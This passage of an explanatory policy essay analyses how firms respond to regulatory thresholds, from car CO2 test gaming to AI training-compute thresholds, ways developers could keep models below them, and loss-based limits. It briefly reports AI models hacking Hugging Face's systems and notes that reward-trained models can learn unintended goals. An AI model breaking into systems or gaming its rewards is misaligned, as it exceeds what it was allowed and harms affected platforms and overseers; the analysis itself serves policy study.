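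The false and relabelled figures could also lead a regulator to set a later threshold in the wrong place. Some sites that appear to hold 50 tonnes actually hold 60, so accident records would make 50 tonnes look more dangerous than it is.

A government can replace tax revenue it loses from one taxpayer by collecting more from another, but a safety regulator can't make up for missing safeguards at one site by adding them at another, because the first site's neighbours would still be unprotected. Carbon dioxide (CO2) from cars is an intermediate case. It does the same damage wherever a car emits it, so a regulator could in principle make up for gaming by tightening the limit for everyone, but only if it knew how much cars really emitted.

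### Cars that did better in the test than on the road

In 2007 the European Commission proposed a limit on the average CO2 emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, to take full effect in 2015. The limit was 130 grams per kilometre, adjusted for weight, and the average in 2007 was 147 grams. Fines rose with each gram above the limit, so the limit was closer to a kink than a notch. A manufacturer whose cars averaged 146 grams would have owed about €1,280 per car.

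Reynaert (2020), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, describes four ways for car manufacturers to comply. They could change prices to sell more low-emission models, design smaller cars, fit more efficient technology, or improve a car's official rating without improving its performance on the road, which Reynaert calls gaming.

The ratings came from a laboratory test in which a driver took a car through a fixed series of speeds on rollers. Manufacturers funded the test facilities. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) reports that manufacturers taped over seams, removed side mirrors and overinflated tyres. The rules did not expressly forbid modifying test cars, so much of this was probably legal avoidance. The campaign group Transport & Environment attributes 5 percentage points of the gap between test and road results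 in 2002 to such loopholes, and 24 points in 2014. It also reports that some cars detected the test and illegally switched to a low-emission mode, which was evasion.

Reynaert and Sallee measured the gap using records from a Dutch fuel-card company. Drivers entered their mileage when they bought fuel, which produced about 24 million observations of fuel use on the road. CO2 emissions are proportional to the fuel a car burns. At the start of the period, cars used about 12% more fuel on the road than in the test. Models released in 2014 used almost 55% more. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the apparent improvement since the new policies began was false.

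Most of the drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people, but that would have widened the gap in the early years too. The increase also remained after adjusting for car model, time of year and distance driven, and it was large for every manufacturer compared. Several countries began to base car taxes on the same ratings at about the same time, so the EU limit was not the only incentive.

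Reynaert's study of seven countries finds that average rated emissions fell by 14% between 2007 and 2011. They fell because ratings improved for cars of the same size and power, not because cars became lighter or less powerful or because sales shifted towards models with lower emissions. These ratings began to improve about 2.4 percentage points a year faster than before, but emissions on the road improved only about 0.7 points a year faster. Reynaert concludes that technology accounted for roughly 30% of the additional fall in ratings and gaming for 70%.

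This is consistent with firms choosing the cheapest response, but the design of the rule affected which response was cheapest. Lighter cars faced stricter targets, so manufacturers gained less by selling more of them.

### Who gained from the gaming

Reynaert then simulated the effects of the limit on one year's new cars, first with the estimated amount of gaming and then with none.

| Effect of the limit | With gaming | With full enforcement |
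|---|---|---|
| Actual CO2 emissions | −4.9% | −12.6% |
| Benefit to car buyers | −€2.57 billion | −€4.45 billion |
| Manufacturers' profits | −€0.60 billion | −€0.95 billion |
| Value of the CO2 saved | +€0.34 billion | +€0.87 billion |

The estimates in euros are uncertain. With gaming, for example, the 90% confidence interval for buyers' losses runs from €0.22 billion to €6.17 billion. The effect on emissions is clearer, and full enforcement would have more than doubled the reduction.

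Full enforcement would not necessarily have made the limit worthwhile. Reynaert valued CO2 at €28 a tonne, and at that price the savings were worth much less than they cost buyers and manufacturers, with or without full enforcement. Enforcement increased the net loss from €2.83 billion to €4.53 billion. It looked better only when Reynaert added two benefits that lawmakers had not aimed for: less traffic, and fuel savings that buyers had undervalued when choosing a car. Reynaert considers the traffic estimate very optimistic. Stopping the gaming would have produced a larger real response, but whether that was desirable depended on its cost.

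Manufacturers gained from gaming because it was cheaper than improving their engines. Buyers gained too, according to Reynaert and Sallee, because manufacturers passed on part of the saving as lower prices. People who trusted the ratings sometimes chose the wrong car, but in the simulations this usually cost them much less than they saved on the price. In Reynaert's model, buyers who believed the false ratings lost €2.62 billion, far less than they would have lost under full enforcement. If manufacturers had faced no limit, gaming would have hurt these buyers, because manufacturers could have charged more for cars that only seemed efficient.

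The harm fell on everyone affected by the extra emissions. Reynaert and Sallee value the gap between apparent and actual emissions savings at $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014, using a price of $40 a tonne. A regulator cannot count on customers to expose this kind of gaming, because they may benefit from it on balance. National authorities did not expose it either. Reynaert cites a European Parliament report which found that France, Germany and Italy had evidence of the problem but failed to act on it.

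Reynaert and Sallee point out that manufacturers could not have helped drivers escape a fuel tax by gaming the test. Drivers pay such a tax on the fuel they actually buy, and that fuel determines how much CO2 they emit. A laboratory rating is only a stand-in for those emissions, as training compute is for the risk an AI model poses. When the law has to rely on a stand-in, each response has the following consequences.

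| Response | Tax revenue | Hazard, compared with no rule | Regulator's information | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real response | Falls, usually along with output | Falls if the measured quantity tracks the hazard; otherwise may stay the same or rise | Accurate about the measured quantity, but possibly misleading about the hazard | Lost business or new equipment; usually rises with distance from the threshold |
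| Avoidance | Falls, moves to another year or moves to another tax | Largely unchanged | Legally correct, but a poorer guide to the activity | Advice and reorganisation, often a fixed cost |
| Evasion | Falls, though fines recover some of it | Unchanged | False | Concealment, expected fines and damage to reputation |

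## Training compute thresholds and the models near them

AI laws use training compute as a stand-in for risk because it used to be a good guide to what a model could do. An article by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, and contributors from Google DeepMind describes the link. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, developers used 90% to 99% of their training compute for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. More compute meant a larger model that had learned from more text, and such models were reliably more capable. Compute also suits regulators because developers decide roughly how much to use before training, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and it can be compared across companies.

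*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, recommends using compute only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would undergo tests and risk assessments, and the results would help determine what safeguards it needed.

### The thresholds and their duties

The European threshold is 10²⁵ FLOPs, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The American ones are ten times higher.

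| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOPs | Notify the European Commission; test the model; assess and reduce its risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOPs | Publish a transparency report for each new model; report critical safety incidents; with revenue above $500 million, also publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, effective January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOPs | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours |

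A general-purpose model above the EU threshold is only presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Californian law has no such flexibility, but it combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, developers who pass only the compute threshold must provide a high-level transparency report. Those who also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Every developer above the compute threshold must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

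SB 53 can apply to a developer before it finishes training a model. The definition in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* includes anyone who has begun to train a model and intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold.

Illinois has also enacted a law on the most advanced models (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), but Congress has not set a federal threshold. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) that Representative Lori Trahan released an updated version of the proposed FRONTIER Act in November. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule, both used 10²⁶ FLOPs before they lapsed.

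These thresholds are notches, since crossing one brings a set of duties all at once. But much of the burden of SB 53 falls on the developer rather than on each model. A large company that has trained one model above 10²⁶ FLOPs already needs a safety framework, so keeping its next model below the threshold lets it avoid little more than a transparency report. The incentive to stay below the threshold is strongest for a company that has never crossed it.

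Firms' incentive to stay below the compute threshold may grow. The recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) include independent testing throughout training and deployment, and giving the state power to order emergency shutdowns. If legislators attached these measures to the threshold, crossing it would cost firms much more than it does now. The threshold may also change, because the state's Department of Technology must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

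### How much compute a model takes

A common estimate of the compute used in pre-training is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and those that it uses to process a given token are active. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. *Scaling laws as governance clocks* gives this approximation in its account of a 2020 paper by the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues.

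A model with 200 billion (2 × 10¹¹) active parameters and 20 trillion (2 × 10¹³) training tokens needs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train. That is more than twice the European threshold but less than a quarter of the American one.

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Above the EU threshold only |
| 83 billion | 20 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Just below the EU threshold |
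| 200 billion | 8.3 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Just below the EU threshold |
| 400 billion | 40 trillion | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | Just below the American threshold |
| 450 billion | 45 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Above both |

The second and third rows are real responses to the European threshold. The developer builds a smaller model or trains it on less text, so training actually takes fewer calculations. If the developer's methods stay the same, the model would normally be less capable.

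Developers can hit a compute target much more precisely than a shopkeeper can hit a sales target, because they choose the size of the model and the amount of training text. To stay below a threshold, they also need to leave room for later training. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the Californian total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. The developer in the fourth row could add only about 4% of its pre-training compute in these stages before reaching the threshold. If developers did try to keep their totals below 10²⁶ FLOPs, outsiders who estimated only pre-training compute would see models cluster somewhat below that figure.

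### Claude models below the American threshold

On 4 December 2026, the AI company Anthropic revealed that many of its leading models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this was true of most Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Outside estimates of their compute had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, adds that Anthropic's figures include training after pre-training, and that many of the models used considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOPs.

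"Most" allows exceptions, and in the same discussion Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOPs.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that a 10²⁶ threshold could miss capable models and that regulators should also consider what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his remarks, Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most companies because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently, though it cannot see competitors' figures.

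McCandlish also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Press coverage quoted in a later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reported that the models carried out 17,600 hacking actions in five days and that one of the two models was unreleased.

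The public evidence does not establish that compute was the reason. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's *reporting* threshold. That could refer to the models' compute, but SB 53 defines reportable incidents largely by death, injury or catastrophic risk. According to the National Law Review, the law is aimed at catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A break-in that injured nobody could fall outside the reporting rules even if both models had used far more than 10²⁶ FLOPs, so lowering the compute threshold would not necessarily bring it within them.

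### The dispute over 10²⁵

Anthropic has also circulated a draft federal bill. A spokesperson said it contains proposals the company has been promoting since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill treats models above 10²⁵ FLOPs as frontier models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, including startups.

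Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports the argument that 10²⁵ is about a hundredth of the compute of leading models, and that large companies can bear compliance costs more easily than small ones. Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakens the first point, since some frontier models had used less than a tenth of the 10²⁷ FLOPs Sacks had in mind. The second point depends on whom the law exempts, since a revenue threshold like California's would spare most startups whatever the compute threshold.

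A lower threshold does not necessarily mean a stricter law. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

### Why a low total does not prove a response

Anthropic's disclosure does not show that the company kept its models small to escape SB 53. A developer who wanted only to avoid the law would have no reason to go far below the threshold, yet many of the models used considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. If Mythos or Fable crossed the threshold, Anthropic already had most of the law's duties. Any model between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOPs would still come under European rules if Anthropic sold it in Europe.

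Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to use less compute. Better methods can produce the same capabilities with fewer calculations, and McCandlish credits such methods with much of the recent growth in what models can do. Smaller models are also usually faster and cheaper to run, which matters to a company with millions of customers.

Chips may be scarce too. A newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimated in May 2026 that demand for the output of AI models was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Chips training the next model cannot serve customers, so a shortage raises the cost of a long training run.

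Economists separate such causes from the effect of a threshold by looking for bunching. Nobody appears to have shown bunching below a compute threshold, and there is hardly enough data to test for it. The Pakistani study of tax notches used the returns of every personal income tax filer in the country. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that in a typical year only about three notable models had used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. With so few models, a researcher cannot estimate how many would fall just below the threshold if the law did not exist.

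Even the available figures are mostly outsiders' guesses, because AI companies usually keep their compute totals secret for competitive reasons. Epoch AI had estimates for only 44 of the 70 notable models of 2023. The estimates can also be far off. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, but after the disclosure he considered a quarter of that, which would put them below the American threshold. If models were sharply clustered at 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, errors of that size would spread the estimates too widely for the cluster to be visible.

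A change in the law could provide better evidence. When South Africa moved a tax limit, the cluster of companies moved with it. If California lowered its threshold to 10²⁵ FLOPs and several developers then reduced their planned runs to just below the new figure, efficiency and chip shortages would not easily explain the reductions. But researchers would need the developers' actual compute totals to detect them.

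### More models above a fixed threshold

The number of models above each threshold should grow quickly if training runs keep getting larger. The first model known to Epoch AI to exceed 10²⁶ FLOPs was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. In May 2025, Epoch AI's central forecast was about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030.

To produce these numbers, Epoch AI projected the largest training run each year from investment, hardware prices and training length, which implied growth of 4.6 times a year. It then assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest one roughly as they had been in the past. The forecast depends heavily on investment and on how many companies can afford frontier models. For 2030, it was 61 models with low investment and only one or two leading developers, and 528 in a boom with many competitors. *Trends in Frontier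 AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028.

Both forecasts predate Anthropic's disclosure. If outsiders have also overestimated the compute of other companies' models, fewer models are above the thresholds today than the forecasts imply. But this would only delay the growth in their number, as long as developers keep building bigger clusters of chips.

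Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either handle many models or raise the threshold over time. Anthropic has proposed lowering it because capable models can now fall below 10²⁶ FLOPs. A fixed threshold may therefore cover many unremarkable models while missing some of the most capable ones.

### Matching a large run with a smaller one

The faster training methods improve, the sooner models with a given level of capability will fall below a fixed compute threshold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and tests on a single scale, which lets them compare models from different years that were never given the same tests. They estimate that better training methods cut the compute needed to reach a given capability to about a sixth each year.

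Suppose a run uses *k* times the threshold. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a developer can match that run from below the threshold after *t* years, where *gᵗ* = *k*, or

*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*.

If a run is ten times over the threshold and efficiency improves sixfold a year, *t* is 2.30 / 1.79, or about 1.3 years. The table also gives the wait if efficiency improves threefold a year.

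| Size of the original run | Wait at 6× a year | Wait at 3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the threshold | 5 months | 8 months |
| 5 times the threshold | 11 months | 18 months |
| 10 times the threshold | 15 months | 25 months |
| 100 times the threshold | 31 months | 50 months |

This calculation assumes that efficiency improves at a steady rate and by the same amount for every model size and type of task, which is unlikely to be exactly true. It also assumes that a developer can use the new methods, although some of them are trade secrets. McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI does more of the research, which would shorten the waits.

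Real responses to tax thresholds are expensive because people give up income or firms turn away customers. An AI developer who stays below a compute threshold gives up time instead. A company competing to have the best model would probably lose far more from a 15-month delay than from publishing a safety framework, and the same might be true of a five-month delay. A company content to be a year or so behind loses much less. It can wait for better methods and then train a model that matches last year's best models without crossing the threshold, perhaps without having thought about the law.

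Developers can also shift compute to a more productive stage of training. Epoch AI and its co-authors compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a model probably built on GPT-4o by adding training in reasoning. That training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a test of difficult science questions and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems, partly because o1-high also spent longer on each answer. According to the article, spending the same compute on more pre-training would barely have changed the scores. A developer could therefore cut pre-training, add some reasoning training and end up with a better model that used less training compute in total.

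For a regulator, such a response is like the chemical site's switch to a smaller quantity of a more dangerous liquid. The developer really uses less compute and reports it truthfully, but the model may be just as dangerous as one above the threshold. At the rate of progress Ho and colleagues report, legislators would have to divide the threshold by six every year to keep covering the same capabilities. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs would fall to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. Anthropic's proposed tenfold cut would offset about 15 months of progress.

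Continually lowering the threshold would bring in ever more small developers, so some researchers have looked for a measure that accounts for efficiency. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies pace their work with shared limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Better methods lower the loss without more compute, so a developer could not stay within such a limit by training more efficiently. But Kaplan notes that pre-training loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A developer could stop pre-training at the limit and continue to make the model more capable by other means.

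## Changing what counts as training compute

A developer can also get below a compute threshold by doing much the same computing but arranging for less of it to count. This is avoidance, similar to that of American firms that became S corporations after 1986 and carried on business as before. It is possible because training has no obvious boundary. In producing a model, a developer may generate text to train on, abandon failed runs and train other models to act as teachers, and someone has to decide which of that computing counts toward the total.

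*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four techniques that could keep a capable model below a threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes rules for counting compute. Both papers predict how developers might behave, and neither documents a company that used one of these techniques to escape a law.

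### What belongs in the total

The EU's AI Act takes a broad view of training compute. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by computer). The European Commission (2025) published guidelines in July of that year with an annex on training compute. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, according to its *General FAQ*. California's total also includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

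Executive Order 14110 was vaguer, because it did not say whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that a developer could have trained a model to just below 10²⁶ FLOPs, then trained it further on general text and called the second stage fine-tuning. They wanted regulators to count fine-tuning only when it exceeded 15% of the original compute. This would exclude ordinary fine-tuning, which typically uses less than 1% as much compute as pre-training.

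They derived the 15% from a scaling law in which a model's loss, or prediction error, is proportional to *C*^(−0.15), where *C* is training compute. Loss varies by about 1% through chance, so they treated a 2% fall as a sign of real improvement. A fall of that size requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times as much compute, an increase of 14.4%.

The 15% rule would create a notch of its own. A developer who used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOPs for pre-training and another 14% of that for fine-tuning would have used 1.03 × 10²⁶ in total, but only the first 9 × 10²⁵ would count. The rule would also miss some training that greatly improves a model, such as the reasoning training behind o1-high, which probably took less than 10% of the original compute. Counting all later training, as the EU and California do, avoids both problems.

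Casper and colleagues would go further. They propose seven principles:

1. Count all the computing and money that a project uses.
2. Leave out open models and data that the developer obtained free from others.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical.
5. Require an itemised report that auditors can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which can trigger the duties.
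7. Update the thresholds and counting rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

The first principle counts abandoned runs, because developers often train several versions of a model and keep the best, and the discarded versions help to produce it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, instead leaves out discarded versions and repeated calculations in its 2024 guidelines. The AI Act's recital covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", which leaves room to argue about whether a discarded run counts.

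Casper and colleagues use the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 to illustrate the problem with counting too narrowly. Its developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million, but that figure left out the costs of DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model from which V3 had partly learned. The example shows how much a total can omit. It is not evidence that the company was avoiding a rule, because no legal threshold was at stake.

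### One model, two totals

In the invented example below, the narrow rule counts only the compute used to train the released model. The broad rule follows the seven principles, so it also counts compute used in the rest of the project, except for safety training.

| Computation, in units of 10²⁵ FLOPs | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the released model | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.2 | 1.2 |
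| Training it to refuse dangerous requests | 0.1 | exempt |
| Generating synthetic data | not counted | 0.8 |
| Abandoned runs | not counted | 1.0 |
| Training a teacher model | not counted | 3.0 |
| Total | 8.8 | 13.5 |

The threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs is 10 in these units, so the same model is below it under the narrow rule and above it under the broad one. Even without the teacher, the broad total would be 10.5.

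The narrow rule also gives developers a reason to move work down the table. A developer whose planned total is 10.4 could generate better synthetic data and cut pre-training by 0.5. If producing the data took 0.5, the project would use as much computing as before and might yield just as good a model, but the counted total would fall to 9.9.

A broad rule would also have to specify whether the 3.0 for a teacher that trains five small models counts once, counts in full for each model, or is divided equally among them. Counting it in full each time could impose the duties on a small model, while dividing it gives the developer a reason to produce more students.

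### Building on an earlier model

Three of the four gaps that Pistillo and Villalobos describe involve training a model further or starting from an earlier one. The fourth involves shifting computation from training to when people use the model.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive fine-tuning of a model below the threshold | None, but the extra compute may not count | Count it above 15% of the original compute |
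| Reuse, in which a new model learns from an older one | Up to about 10 times | Cover the new model if the older one was above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold |
| Expansion, in which the developer adds untrained parts to a trained model | 20% to 76% | Lower the threshold to a half or a fifth |
| More computation for each answer | About 100 times | Add an equivalent amount to the training total |

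The best-known form of reuse is distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the output of a large "teacher" model. The tenfold saving is probably too high an estimate for distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos base it partly on students that were about a tenth of their teacher's size, but a smaller model may be less capable. In the direct comparison they present, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than models trained without a teacher, a 2.5-fold saving. The stronger evidence for a tenfold saving comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent with expert teachers matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps.

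The most worrying version involves what Pistillo and Villalobos call an "incognito" model. A developer trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a student below the threshold. Writing before the EU guidelines appeared, they found that the AI Act did not address reuse. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the guidelines now add the original model's compute to that of the distillation when deciding whether the result is a general-purpose model. If the same count applies at 10²⁵ FLOPs, a student's total includes its teacher's compute, and the developer would have to hide the teacher to benefit, which would be evasion.

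Open models are harder to deal with. Casper and colleagues would not count the compute used to train them, because it is often impossible to trace and anyone can use the models anyway. But a developer could then spend 8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs on a half-finished model, publish it, download it and add another 3 × 10²⁵, and only the 3 × 10²⁵ would count. They therefore suggest counting the compute of any open model that the same developer released in the previous six months or so. The developer could still wait seven months, though the delay would hurt a company competing for the lead.

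### Computation after training

A trained model can often give better answers if it computes for longer, for example by producing many solutions and choosing the best. In one coding test that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, using a thousand times more computation per question improved performance more than a hundredfold increase in training compute would. They estimate that, in general, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs could use extra computation per question to perform like one trained with 10²⁶.

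The AI Act does not appear to count the computation used to produce answers that a developer sells to customers. The same computation would count if the developer used the answers as synthetic training data. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that frontier AI laws relied largely on the assumption that bigger pre-training runs would produce more advanced capabilities, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use.

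Cost limits this response. Making every answer take a thousand times more computation would make a mass-market chatbot too expensive to run. It might be worthwhile for a few valuable tasks, such as finding a flaw in an important computer system, which are also the tasks most likely to worry a regulator. But adding this computation to the training total would be difficult, because the amount varies by request and a developer cannot know before release how much customers will use.

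### The one-third rule for modified models

The EU's July 2025 guidelines set a second threshold for firms that modify someone else's model. Such a firm becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than one third of the compute that was used to train the original. The Commission expects to revise the guidelines as technology changes, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

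Suppose a firm wants to spend 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs on modifying a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ to train. That is 40% of the original compute, which is above the one-third threshold, so the firm becomes the provider. It could cut the modification to just under 10²⁵ FLOPs, which would be a real response. It could also start from a model that took 4 × 10²⁵, because the same modification would then be only 30% of the original. A threshold set as a share of the original compute gives firms a reason to start from larger models. Two firms could also stay below the threshold by modifying the model in turn, each using less than a third of the original compute, unless the regulator added their compute together.

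One third more compute lowers loss by about 4% under the scaling law behind the 15% proposal. Few firms are likely to be near the one-third threshold now, because ordinary fine-tuning uses so little compute. Firms that buy or download a strong model and add a great deal of reinforcement learning are the most likely to approach it, but they could change the model's abilities substantially and stay well below one third.

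### Limits on pre-training loss

Jakub Pachocki has proposed limits on pre-training loss, which would cover less of the training process than a compute threshold that includes every stage. Kaplan responded in December 2026 with three objections, the first being that pre-training loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's own models illustrate.

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pre-training loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A rule against training a model to a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

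Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make the measured loss worse without making the model worse. In an extreme case, a model that could never produce the letter Z would have infinite loss on any text containing one, but could still be very capable (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). An auditor would notice that trick, but might struggle to judge an unusual training objective or a new way of dividing text into tokens. Losses are hard to compare even when developers report them honestly. Anthropic's models, for example, use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

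The third objection is that a limit on pre-training would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this riskier, because a model that learns from rewards may learn to pursue something its developers did not intend. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, adds that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. The limit could thus move effort to a more dangerous stage of training that it does not count. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that laboratories could also use the delay to find better training methods.

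This prediction comes from a senior officer of a company the limit would restrict. The figures show that reinforcement learning can raise capability without lowering loss. But laboratories adopted it without any such limit, so the figures do not show how much further a limit would push them towards it. Larsen and colleagues accept most of the criticism but still favour the limit as a first standard that the industry could improve.

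A loss limit has the clear advantage over a compute threshold that it captures progress from better training methods. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. A compute threshold would miss any part of that acceleration that came from better methods. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made a similar point in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

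### Release dates and company structure

Slemrod ranked changes of timing first among responses to tax, but the duties at compute thresholds leave less room for them. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the EU threshold or expecting to meet it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Releasing the model later therefore does not delay the notice. California's definition likewise covers a developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take over the threshold.

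Duties that begin at release are easier to postpone, because a company can use a model internally first. Such internal use is well documented. The system with the lowest loss on Anthropic's published curve was its most capable internally deployed one, which it had not released, and one of the two models in the Hugging Face hack was also unreleased. Internal use doesn't by itself show avoidance, since companies may hold a model back to test it or because they lack the chips to serve customers. If a new law covered only models released after a certain date, a rush of releases just before that date would be better evidence of avoidance, like the share sales of December 1986.

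Avoidance through legal form is so far only a prediction. California's heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that earns $600 million might put its laboratory into a separate firm that earns almost nothing and licenses its models to the parent. Whether this would work depends on how a law treats affiliates (companies under common control). Casper and colleagues count legal entities in formal partnership as one developer, so that partners cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a model's training between them. Firms that cooperate without a contract would be harder to catch.

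### Closing the gaps

The most direct remedy is to count more kinds of compute. Under the broad rule in the example, moving work from pre-training to synthetic data does not help a developer stay under the threshold. Like a broader tax base, a broader count is harder to administer. An auditor may need to see most of a company's computing to check a figure for abandoned runs, and basic research that helps several models cannot be assigned to just one of them. Itemised reports would at least show how the developer had decided what to include. The EU already requires developers to supply their estimate and the method behind it.

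A broader count also makes the law stricter unless legislators raise the threshold to match. In the example, it increases the total for the same model by about half. A separate cost threshold would catch some projects that a compute threshold misses, such as those that pay people to write training material instead of generating it by computer.

Legislators could also let a regulator disregard any arrangement whose main purpose is to stay below a threshold. Tax authorities use such clauses, but purpose would be hard to prove for AI training. Distillation makes a model cheaper to run and reinforcement learning makes it more useful, so a developer can nearly always give a commercial reason for using either. The Commission's power to designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOPs is more promising, because it depends on what the model can do and the Commission does not have to prove motive.

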